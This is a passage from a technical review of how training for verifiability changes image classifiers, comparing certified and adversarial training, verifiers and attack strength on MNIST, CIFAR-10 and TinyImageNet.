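Kai Jia and Martin Rinard changed the network far more in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*. Except for those that produce the final scores, the units in their networks output only 0 or 1, and each weight is −1, 0 or 1. Such a unit amounts to a counting rule, such as "turn on if at least five of these inputs are on". Solvers for true-or-false logic can handle these rules without the rounding errors that affect ordinary networks.

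The training was also designed to make the rules easier to solve. It removed weights evenly across the layers and penalised rules with a threshold above five. The next table shows the effect of the threshold penalty on adversarially trained networks. Solving times are averages over 40 images, with a limit of one hour per image.

| Binarized network | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy (PGD) | True robust accuracy | Solving time |
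|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3, no penalty | 98.88% | 89.23% | at most 89.23% | 2,443 seconds |
| MNIST, 0.3, strongest penalty | 96.26% | 87.82% | exactly 72.48% | 0.005 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, no penalty | 53.91% | 15.32% | at most 15.32% | 206 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, strongest penalty | 35.17% | 24.69% | exactly 20.08% | 0.009 seconds |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty made the network more robust, because its exact robust accuracy of 20.08% is above the upper bound for the original network. It also lowered clean accuracy by almost 19 points. The MNIST results don't show whether the penalty improved robustness, since the original's true robust accuracy could be above or below 72.48%.

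Jia and Rinard verified binarized networks with no timeouts, so they could measure exact robust accuracy on the full test set, but their results may not apply to ReLU networks. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, their best network had a robust accuracy of 30.49%, compared with at least 45.93% for the small ReLU network of Xiao and colleagues.

Findings about attacks may transfer even less well. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so PGD needs an approximation. With a standard approximation in both training and attack, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 22.79% under PGD and 11.13% by exact verification. With an approximation tuned to strengthen the attack, the figures were 24.69% and 20.08%. Much of the gap in the first case probably came from the binary units.

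### Training units to behave consistently

Later methods try to stabilise ReLUs without computing limits for every unit during training. Liu and colleagues search for a permitted perturbation that most changes the pattern of values inside the network, then train the network to reduce that change. They measure this change with cosine similarity, which compares the values across a whole layer, and also penalise changes in the output. They expected the method to work better across several radii because it does not depend on limits computed for one radius.

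They trained MNIST networks for a radius of 0.3 and verified them on 1,000 images. These are the results for the largest architecture at a test radius of 0.2:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy (PGD) | Certified accuracy | Stable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.3% | 95.5% | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Stability loss | 99.3% | 96.0% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Consistent behaviour | 99.0% | 96.0% | 46.3% | 68.7% |

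These networks have almost the same accuracy on clean images and under attack, but their certified accuracies differ by up to 46 points. This difference probably comes much more from the verifier than from the networks' robustness. At a radius of 0.3, more than half the units in the consistent network were still stable, yet the verifier could not prove any image robust.

Consistency reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10. With the largest architecture, clean accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 75.5% for adversarial training. At a test radius of 2/255, certified accuracy was higher (39% versus 9%), but attack accuracy was lower (57.8% versus 64.5%).

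Liu and colleagues also compared methods at similar clean accuracies, so that none could do better just by giving up accuracy. Their method still proved the most images robust and usually had higher attack accuracy. The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore depends partly on how strongly developers apply the method.

*Training for Verification* (Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 ways of stabilising units on networks with no adversarial training. One was to adjust a unit's bias, the constant added to its weighted sum. For example, if the sum ranges from −0.2 to 2.2 over a set of inputs, adding 0.2 keeps the unit on for all of them but also changes its response to other inputs.

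In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the best methods raised the share of stable units by 26 percentage points on a two-layer MNIST network and by 55 on a six-layer one, without reducing clean accuracy. They helped little on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where most units were already stable. But the experiments counted a problem as solved whether the verifier found a proof or an adversarial example, so the main results do not show whether the networks became more or less robust.

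### When certified accuracy rises and robustness probably falls

In *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) replaced many unstable ReLUs with linear functions. They chose units whose ranges had the most influence on the next layer, retrained the networks adversarially, and added an ℓ1 penalty, weight pruning and a new stability loss. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255.

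| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy (PGD) | Certified accuracy (first 1,000 images) | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvBig, before | 86.76% | 73.98% | 1.5% | 17.75% |
| ConvBig, after | 69.39% | 55.88% | 50.6% | 2.94% |
| ConvHuge (17 million parameters), before | 89.56% | 74.06% | 0.2% | 17.32% |
| ConvHuge, after | 68.86% | 55.80% | 51.4% | 1.21% |

Certified accuracy rose by about 50 points on both networks, but true robust accuracy very probably fell. If the original ConvBig network was no more robust than the altered one, PGD overestimated its robust accuracy by at least 18 points, even with 100 starts per image. At the same radius, a weaker version of PGD overestimated the robust accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' two small CIFAR-10 networks by at most about six points.

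The larger network did not seem to have more spare capacity. It lost 20.7 points of clean accuracy, compared with 17.4 for ConvBig, although it also lost a larger share of its unstable ReLUs.

Too much stability can reduce robustness even on MNIST. At a radius of 0.1, Han and Kim compared their method with an older ReLU replacement method combined with Xiao and colleagues' stability loss. Their network had 0.25% unstable ReLUs and an attack accuracy of 86.65%, while the other had 5.05% unstable ReLUs and a certified accuracy of 95.3%. The network with more stable units was therefore less robust, though the two methods also differ in which units they replace.

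Other researchers report that making a network easier to verify also made it more robust. *VNN* (2023) describes a method that removes weights from a trained network while keeping its accuracy about the same, and tests it on MNIST and two collections of medical recordings. Whether robustness rises or falls thus seems to depend on the method, how strongly it is applied, and the data.

### Can a result for the altered network apply to the original?

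*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) criticises stability training and linear replacement because they "do not verify the original neural network". Its proposed verifier speeds up the proof without changing the network, by looking for units that become stable as it splits the problem into cases.

An adversarial example found on a pruned network is easy to check by running the original network on it. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) uses a pruned network to search for adversarial inputs to the original. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, this was faster in most cases than searching the original directly. It worked even when pruning had reduced the network's accuracy almost to that of random guessing.

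A proof that a pruned network is robust applies to the original only under stricter conditions. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) considers the case where the two networks' output scores differ by at most τ for every permitted perturbation. The original's score for the correct class can then be up to τ lower, and its score for a wrong class up to τ higher, so its margin can be up to 2τ smaller. If the pruned network's smallest margin is greater than 2τ, the original is robust too.

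For example, if the smallest margin is 1.0 and τ is 0.3, the original network's margin is at least 0.4. If τ is 0.6, the proof no longer applies to the original. The condition has to hold for every permitted perturbation, so it requires a proven limit on the difference between the two networks over the whole region, not just a comparison on test images. Proving that limit may be difficult when the original has many unstable ReLUs.

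## How does training on interval bounds change the network being measured?

Xiao and colleagues used interval bounds to count and reduce unstable units. Developers can also train directly on the bounds by minimising the worst-case loss that interval bound propagation (IBP) computes. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best current methods for training verifiable networks rely on IBP. These methods produce networks with millions of parameters for which a complete verifier can determine robustness on almost every image. However, their accuracy on unaltered photographs is often at least ten percentage points lower than that of adversarially trained networks.

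### Intervals as a training loss

IBP describes the possible values in each layer as a box, with a centre c and a radius δ for every unit. At the input, c is the image and every radius equals ε. A layer with weights W and biases b changes the box as follows:

new centre = W·c + b

new radius = |W|·δ

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces the lower limit c − δ and the upper limit c + δ with zero wherever they are negative. After the last layer, the result is an upper limit uᵢ on how far the score of each wrong class i can exceed the score of the correct class. The training loss for one image is

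loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ))

where the sum covers the wrong classes. Ordinary training uses the same formula with the actual score differences for the unaltered image. If every uᵢ is negative, the intervals alone prove the image robust. Developers usually start training with a radius of zero and raise it gradually, which keeps the training stable.

Interval bounds are loose because they ignore cancellation. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, and each can change by up to 0.1. One hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂ and the other x₁ − x₂, and both are always on. The output adds them, which gives 2x₁, so it lies between 1.8 and 2.2. But IBP gives each hidden unit a radius of 0.2 and the output a radius of 0.4, so its bounds on the output are 1.6 and 2.4. If the classification is correct whenever the output exceeds 1.7, the network is robust, but IBP cannot prove it.

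Training can remove this looseness by reducing the weights on x₂ to zero. Both hidden units then compute x₁, the output is still 2x₁, and the interval limits are exact. If a second output depended on x₂, though, the two weights on x₂ could not both be zero, and removing the looseness would require a separate hidden unit for each input.

### Why training makes the intervals tight

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures looseness with a ratio called tightness, which is the radius of the smallest box containing all possible outputs divided by the radius that IBP computes. In the example, the change raises tightness from 0.5 to 1.

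In a network without ReLUs, each input can influence an output along many paths, one through each hidden unit. The ratio is 1, meaning the intervals are exact, only if all the paths between a given input and a given output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. Under this condition, training a two-layer network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights can freely set only 2d − 1 of the d² signs that determine whether each input raises or lowers each output. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 signs out of 100.

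Random initial weights are far from meeting this condition. With 500 hidden units, expected tightness is about 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Each further pair of layers multiplies the error. Mao, Müller and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, the extra loss from the intervals pushes a linear network towards higher tightness.

To test this on ReLU networks, they fixed every unit in the state it has for the unaltered image, which makes the network linear near that image. On a small MNIST network, the tightness computed with this approximation differed from the exact value by about 2% at a radius of 0.1. The table shows results for a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. COLT trains on bounds tighter than interval bounds, and its accuracies come from earlier work.

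| Training method | ε | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Intervals were about a thousand times too wide for the adversarially trained network at 2/255, but nearly exact for the IBP network at 8/255. Verification does not require tight intervals, however, because a complete verifier can make up for loose ones. At 2/255, COLT had a tightness of only 0.009 but a higher certified accuracy than IBP. At 8/255, IBP had the higher certified accuracy.

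Training on the tightest available bounds usually gives worse networks. Mao, Müller and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the loss function becoming harder to minimise.

Interval training also affects which architectures researchers choose. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share of training images that intervals could certify kept rising as networks got wider, but it peaked at seven layers and fell in deeper networks. This fits the popularity of CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network that Kaulen and colleagues describe as the standard architecture for evaluating certified training. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from one design that suits intervals well.

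### Can an interval-trained network represent any function?

In principle, a network can be both accurate and certifiable with intervals. According to Mao, Müller and colleagues, Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that ReLU networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, for some simple functions, interval analysis cannot certify any network as completely robust. The limit is stricter for networks with a single hidden layer. When the correct label alternates along a line, interval analysis cannot prove such a network robust if the label flips at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 times, where α is the required radius as a fraction of the largest possible radius. For α = 0.5, that is nine flips.

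The two results are compatible, because a network can approximate a function very closely without interval bounds proving all of that function's robustness. Neither result covers how large the network must be or whether training can find it. The loss of accuracy in practice probably comes more from limited network size and difficult training than from these theoretical limits.

### Two ways to weaken the pressure

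SABR uses an attack to find a permitted image with a high loss, then computes interval bounds only over a smaller box, of radius λε, around that image. The method is the same as IBP when λ = 1 and adversarial training when λ = 0. For any λ below 1, the loss no longer covers every permitted perturbation, so a low loss does not prove robustness and a verifier has to check the finished network.

MTL-IBP keeps the full box but gives it less weight. Its loss is

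(1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss

Mao, Müller and colleagues found that tightness depends mostly on the size of the box that training propagates, not on the radius at which the network is meant to be robust. As they reduced λ at a radius of 2/255, clean and certified accuracy both rose until λ reached about 0.4, so full interval training was stricter than verification required.

The best settings for MTL-IBP and SABR differ greatly between test radii. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) tuned both methods on CIFAR-10 in *CTBENCH*. For a test radius of 2/255, the best MTL-IBP weight was α = 0.01 and the best SABR box radius was 0.3/255. For 8/255, they were 0.5 and 5.6/255. Training at the smaller radius is therefore mostly adversarial, with a little interval loss added, while interval bounds still have much of the influence on training at the larger one.

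### Eight training methods on one architecture

Earlier papers compared certified training methods using different schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. Mao, Balauca and Vechev instead trained CNN7, which has over ten million parameters, with eight methods and tuned each method. They checked the networks with MN-BaB, a complete verifier, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

Two of the methods are adversarial: PGD, and a refinement of it called EDAC. The other six use intervals. Besides IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, they include CROWN-IBP, which tightens the bound on the final output, and TAPS, which uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's smaller box. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where an ordinarily trained CNN7 has a clean accuracy of 91.27%:

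| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified by intervals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | none of 10 images | – |
| EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | none of 10 images | – |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 54.22% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% | 49.92% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% | 28.22% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 66.09% | 64.21% | 0.72% |
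| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 12.12% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 0.62% |

For the adversarially trained networks, the verifier ran only on the first ten test images and proved none of them robust. If those images are like a random sample, zero out of ten is still compatible with a certified accuracy of up to about 26%. The true figure is probably much closer to zero, since certified accuracy at the same radius was below 2% for Han and Kim's adversarially trained networks before they replaced any ReLUs. Both CTBench networks also had an ℓ1 penalty, so that penalty alone did not make a network of this size verifiable.

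The table also shows that MTL-IBP depends much more on complete verification than plain IBP does. For the MTL-IBP network, intervals alone certify less than 1% of images, while MN-BaB certifies 64.41%. For the plain IBP network, MN-BaB adds less than two percentage points to what intervals certify.

EDAC leads MTL-IBP by 10.4 points in clean accuracy and 4.7 points in attack accuracy. The clean accuracy lead is certain for these two networks, but EDAC may not lead in true robust accuracy. The MTL-IBP network's true robust accuracy lies between 64.41% and 67.69%, so the EDAC network is more robust unless the attack overstated EDAC's robust accuracy by at least 4.7 points. Mao, Balauca and Vechev also attacked the networks differently, using AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, on the adversarially trained networks and PGD plus the verifier's own search on the others.

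The next table compares EDAC with the interval-based method that had the highest certified accuracy in each setting. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data and radius | EDAC: clean | EDAC: attack | Best interval-based method | Clean | Attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.58% | 98.95% | TAPS | 99.16% | 98.58% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.51% | 95.02% | TAPS | 98.56% | 94.66% | 93.95% |
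| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 89.18% | 72.42% | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.95% | 42.48% | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.79% | 33.16% | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

On MNIST at 0.1, certified training lowers clean accuracy by only 0.42 points, although that doubles the number of misclassified digits, from 42 to 84 in 10,000. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it lowers clean accuracy by almost 25 points. Xiao and colleagues' stability loss also reduced accuracy far more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

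The 8/255 results also depend on how a study defines robustness. The EDAC network has higher accuracy under attack over the whole test set. Among the images that each network classifies correctly when unperturbed, however, the attack fails on 66% for MTL-IBP and 54% for EDAC, so the interval-trained MTL-IBP network looks more robust. This second comparison is biased, because the 54% of test images that MTL-IBP classifies correctly are probably easier on average than the 79% that EDAC classifies correctly.

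The interval-based methods have higher accuracy under attack than plain PGD training at large radii. At 8/255, SABR reaches 36.11% under attack and PGD 35.93%, although SABR's clean accuracy is 26 points lower. On MNIST at 0.3, TAPS leads PGD by 0.8 points under attack. Certified training therefore does not always reduce robustness, even when it greatly reduces clean accuracy.

### What differs inside the networks

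Mao, Balauca and Vechev also looked at the units to see whether interval-trained networks work the same way as adversarially trained ones, because the accuracies alone do not show this.

They estimated the share of unstable units by drawing 50 random perturbations of each image and counting the units that changed state. On MNIST at 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many as the EDAC network. Sampling can miss unstable units, so it gives a lower bound on their share. For the interval-trained networks, interval bounds give an upper limit, which shows that sampling missed few. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share was between 0.97% (sampling) and 1.26% (intervals) for IBP, and between 1.53% and 3.42% for MTL-IBP. EDAC has no such upper limit, so the true difference may be more than threefold.

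Adversarial training also produced far fewer unstable units than ordinary training. Carlini and colleagues had looked for this difference in their tiny networks, using a cruder count, but had not found it.

A second measurement was the share of units that are on for the unaltered image. A unit that is safely off outputs exactly zero and adds nothing to the width of the intervals, so training on intervals favors turning units off. The ordinarily trained MNIST network had 43% of its units on. At a radius of 0.1, the TAPS and MTL-IBP networks had fewer units on than the IBP network and were more accurate, although researchers had thought that turning too many units off hurts accuracy. TAPS, MTL-IBP and EDAC kept more units on at 0.3 than at 0.1, but IBP did not. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial methods kept more units on at the larger radius but none of the interval-based methods did, which may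 partly explain why certified training loses so much accuracy at 8/255.

The relationship between tightness and certified accuracy also depended on the radius. At the small radii on both datasets, networks with looser intervals had higher certified accuracy, and the best had a tightness close to zero. At the large radii, tightness was much higher for all the interval-based methods and no longer predicted which network was best.

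Mao, Balauca and Vechev also checked whether the six interval-trained networks fail on the same images. For each test image, they counted how many of the six networks the verifier could certify, then compared these counts with those expected if the networks failed independently.

| Data and radius | Certified on no network | Expected if independent | Certified on all six | Expected if independent |
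|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

Interval-trained networks fail on largely the same images, so results from six of them provide much less evidence than six independent results would. Interval training causes only part of this overlap, because some images are hard for almost any classifier. Comparing these networks with adversarially trained ones could separate the two causes, but the verifier cannot certify enough images on the adversarially trained networks.

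The choice of verifier hardly mattered here. When Mao, Balauca and Vechev ran a second complete verifier, OVAL, on CIFAR-10, it disagreed with the first on only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and nine at 8/255. But König's verifiers solved very different numbers of cases on a more varied collection of networks. Certified training thus seems to remove most of the selection that happens when a verifier finishes on only some images, but not the selection of the networks themselves.

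The last test used images with ordinary damage, such as blur, noise or changed brightness, that none of the networks had seen in training. The score was accuracy on the damaged images divided by clean accuracy. Adversarial and certified training both helped with blur, noise and pixelation, but did worse than ordinary training when the brightness or contrast of the whole image changed. On MNIST, certified training did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges, but worse on images with an added stripe. Dividing by clean accuracy favours networks with low clean accuracy, so on CIFAR-10 a network can score high despite low accuracy on the damaged images. Still, the results for different kinds of damage suggest that adversarial and certified training lead networks to rely on different features of the image.

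### Trade-off curves instead of single results

CTBench reports results for only one setting per method, chosen mainly for high certified accuracy. Another setting might have slightly lower certified accuracy but much higher clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for each method's whole trade-off curve. A setting is on this curve if no other setting found is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They ran 300 automatic trials per method and dataset, with CNN7 as the main architecture.

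The search showed that much of the apparent downside of certified training came from poor tuning. The table compares CTBench results with points on the new curves.

| Data, radius and method | CTBench: clean | CTBench: certified | New curve: clean | New curve: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
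| CIFAR-10, 8/255, SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

Both accuracies improved in three of the four rows. At 8/255, SABR gained more than three points of clean accuracy but lost one point of certified accuracy. The older methods also caught up. IBP and CROWN-IBP gave some of the best available trade-offs at 8/255, and Kaulen and colleagues concluded that progress at this radius has stalled.

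The search also favored networks that incomplete verifiers could certify. Complete verification of every trial would have taken too long, so the search ranked settings by how many images these verifiers certified and ran α,β-CROWN only on the best. For IBP at 8/255, this ranking matched the final one perfectly. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation was only 0.33 over ten settings, so the search may have discarded some accurate MTL-IBP networks whose robustness only a complete verifier could prove.

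Most published figures also come from settings that researchers tuned on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set taken from the training images. On the test set, the resulting curves were lower throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They concluded that earlier results were substantially inflated. Part of the drop might come from training on fewer images, unless they retrained the chosen networks on the full training set.

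The time limit mattered much less. Kaulen and colleagues report that cutting it from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 curves essentially unchanged. At 2/255, this reduced the combined verification time for SABR and MTL-IBP from about 2,900 to 435 hours. A closer comparison in their appendix shows that the shorter limit recovered most of the settings on the curves, and that certified accuracy still rose somewhat with more time. A short limit is therefore good enough for choosing between interval-trained networks, but not for measuring their exact robust accuracy. It would not help with the adversarially trained CNN7, for which even 1,000 seconds produced no proofs.

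### Is the difference shrinking?

The six networks in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, all trained with MTL-IBP, are among the most accurate interval-trained networks available. Ladner and colleagues report α,β-CROWN results for all 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The wide CNN7 has twice as many filters in each convolutional layer as the standard CNN7. The last column shows the highest robust accuracy that the results allow, which is the certified accuracy plus the timeouts.

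| Data and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
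| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the gap in clean accuracy is shrinking. EDAC led the CTBench version of MTL-IBP by 10.4 points, but it leads the new standard CNN7 by 5.6 and the wide one by 3.8. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard one's, but it may still be more robust, because the verifier left more than twice as many of its images undecided.

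Exact measurement becomes harder as the networks more closely resemble adversarially trained ones. The next table orders the CIFAR-10 networks by clean accuracy. For the CTBench networks, the undecided share is attack accuracy minus certified accuracy.

| Network | 2/255: clean | 2/255: undecided | 8/255: clean | 8/255: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (CTBench) | 67.49% | 0.11% | 48.51% | 0.20% |
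| MTL-IBP (CTBench) | 78.82% | 3.28% | 54.28% | 0.61% |
| MTL-IBP (2026) | 83.54% | 6.58% | 57.19% | 1.34% |
| MTL-IBP, wide (2026) | 85.37% | 14.33% | 57.74% | 1.32% |
| EDAC (CTBench) | 89.18% | up to 72% | 78.95% | up to 42% |

The trend at 2/255 comes from studies that used different verifiers and computers, so it is not a controlled comparison. The benchmark's designer also wanted networks that are hard to verify, so other networks with the same clean accuracy might have fewer timeouts. Still, the trend fits the mechanism, because a weaker interval loss leaves the network freer to use units that switch and paths that cancel, which improves accuracy but gives the verifier more cases to examine.

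At 8/255, the difference has hardly shrunk. The best clean accuracy rose from 54.28% to 57.74%, which is still 21 points below EDAC, and doubling the width added only about half a point. The verifier settles almost 99% of images on these networks, so the main obstacle at this radius is the lack of a training method that keeps the network accurate, rather than verification time. In these studies, no CIFAR-10 network that a verifier could measure at 8/255 has a clean accuracy above 58%, while both adversarially trained networks are above 78%.

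## Do the findings hold for ordinarily trained networks of similar size?

Researchers can check findings from verified networks against networks of similar size that nobody adapted for verification. Exact results exist for some of these networks, mostly MNIST classifiers. For the rest, attacks and partial proofs give only a range of possible robustness values.

### Do attacks come close to the worst case?

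Attacks are nearly optimal on many networks trained with certified methods. In CTBench, for example, the plain IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had an accuracy under attack only 0.11 percentage points above its certified accuracy.

The training that makes these networks easy to verify probably also makes them easy to attack. They have few unstable ReLUs, and if no unit can switch state, the network is linear over the permitted region. An attack then reaches the lowest possible margin in a single step by using the gradient to find which direction lowers the margin for each input value and moving the value by ε in that direction.

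An unstable unit can send the attack the wrong way. Suppose that x can move between −1 and 1 from a starting value of 0, and that

margin = 0.5 − 0.3x − 2·ReLU(−x − 0.5)

At x = 0 the ReLU is off and the margin falls slowly to the right, so the attack ends at x = 1 with a margin of 0.2. But the margin at x = −1 is −0.2, which makes that point an adversarial example. A random start leads there only if it lies below −0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Ten random starts would have a 94% chance of finding it. In a photograph, which has thousands of input values, the share of useful starting points can be far smaller.

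PGD can overstate robust accuracy much more on adversarially trained networks than on certified ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested a 28-layer CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples from a fast one-step attack. At 8/255, the network kept 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack, so PGD overstated its robust accuracy by at least 8.88 points. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are improved versions of PGD, and another, Square, does not use gradients.

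Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, attribute part of PGD's weakness to the loss it maximizes. The usual loss pushes up the scores of all the wrong classes at once, so the attack may never concentrate on the one class it could reach. Their attack instead increases the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. They report that it consistently beat earlier single attacks on 29 of the top-ranked networks on RobustBench.

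RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), it lists 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. Nobody knows how far their scores exceed their true robust accuracy.

Running the same attacks for longer seems to change the scores very little. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, among other reductions. The resulting accuracies were only about 0.5% higher than those on the leaderboard.

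Choosing better targets can still help. AutoAttack targets the incorrect classes with the highest scores. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) instead assumes that the network is almost linear around the image and targets the classes that would then be easiest to reach. In a linear network, the easiest class is the one with the smallest margin relative to the size of its gradient, which may not be the one with the highest score. MALT beat AutoAttack on several robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks and ran more than five times faster. Its success suggests that these networks are close enough to linear for gradients to be a good guide.

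The choice of attack matters far more for some other defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) asked language models to write attacks against published defences. One defence's accuracy was 84.6% on clean inputs and 83.8% under one model's attack, but only 0.7% under another model's attack. Several other defences withstood every attack, but perhaps only because the attacks were poor.

The finding that attacks are nearly optimal therefore doesn't transfer to PGD on adversarially trained networks. It is unclear whether it holds for AutoAttack and its successors. The small gains from extra effort suggest that these attacks are close to the worst case, but they use similar methods and could miss the same adversarial examples. For networks with no robust training, how close the attacks are to optimal hardly matters at the radii researchers usually test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack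 pushes nearly all such networks below 10% accuracy, so their true robust accuracy must also be below 10%.

### Can a network hide adversarial examples from strong attacks?

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain adversarial examples that strong attacks miss, to catch verifiers that report false proofs.

They built 26 small networks with two output classes and between 10 and 75 input values. The data were random numbers with random labels. For each network, they chose ten inputs and planted one adversarial example near each, moving every input value by at least 98% of the permitted radius in a random direction. Ten more inputs had nothing planted near them.

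The training loss had two parts. The first made the network misclassify the planted points, but only by a margin of 0.01, because a larger margin would have made the points easier for an attack to find. The second was adversarial training on all 20 inputs, which removed the adversarial examples that PGD could find. Because each round of training tended to undo the previous ones, Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained on the perturbations from the latest 300 rounds together.

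They then attacked the finished networks with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted examples. These examples sit in tiny regions. On two networks that the researchers examined, the distance from a planted example to the nearest correctly classified point averaged about 0.0003 and 0.0007, compared with permitted radii of 0.5 and 0.2.

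This shows that strong attacks can fail on a network that isn't robust. It doesn't show how often such pockets occur in networks not trained to have them. The researchers chose the planted points, and the networks had only 20 inputs to fit. Hiding the points also took special training. When the researchers trained only on the latest perturbation, as ordinary adversarial training does, no planted points stayed hidden in any of the four settings they tested. Without the limit on the wrong class's lead, an average of at most 1.2 out of ten stayed hidden.

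That result is mildly reassuring about ordinary adversarial training, but it concerns only planted examples. Accidental pockets would be just as hard to find, and nobody would know in advance where to look.

The verifiers also missed most of the hidden examples. With a 100-second limit, they usually returned no result, as they often do for robust images.

In the tests, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported false proofs for planted examples on some networks with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. Both used a library that handled that layer incorrectly, an error its developers have since fixed. A 2023 version of Marabou also reported false proofs for a network with tanh units and for small vision transformers. No verifier reported a false proof on the ReLU networks made only of convolutional and fully connected layers, the type used for most of the exact results on MNIST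 and CIFAR-10.

### Does adversarial training raise true robustness?

The 2017 experiment that proved a benefit from adversarial training used a network with 72 hidden units. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, using networks with up to several thousand units for MNIST and larger ones for photographs. They measured each image's critical radius, which is the largest radius at which the verifier can prove the image robust and is just below the minimal distortion.

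The search for the critical radius tested fixed radii, with up to an hour for each test. If the verifier fails at some radii, the search leaves a gap between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest one with a known adversarial example. The table gives the average of each limit over the MNIST test images that each network classifies correctly. The average upper limit is the paper's average critical radius plus its average gap.

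| MNIST network | Training | Clean accuracy | Average critical radius | Images with failed tests inside the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 512 units | Ordinary | 75.7% | 0.031 to 0.033 | 5% |
| Fully connected, 512 units | One-step adversarial | 91.0% | 0.174 to 0.177 | 31% |
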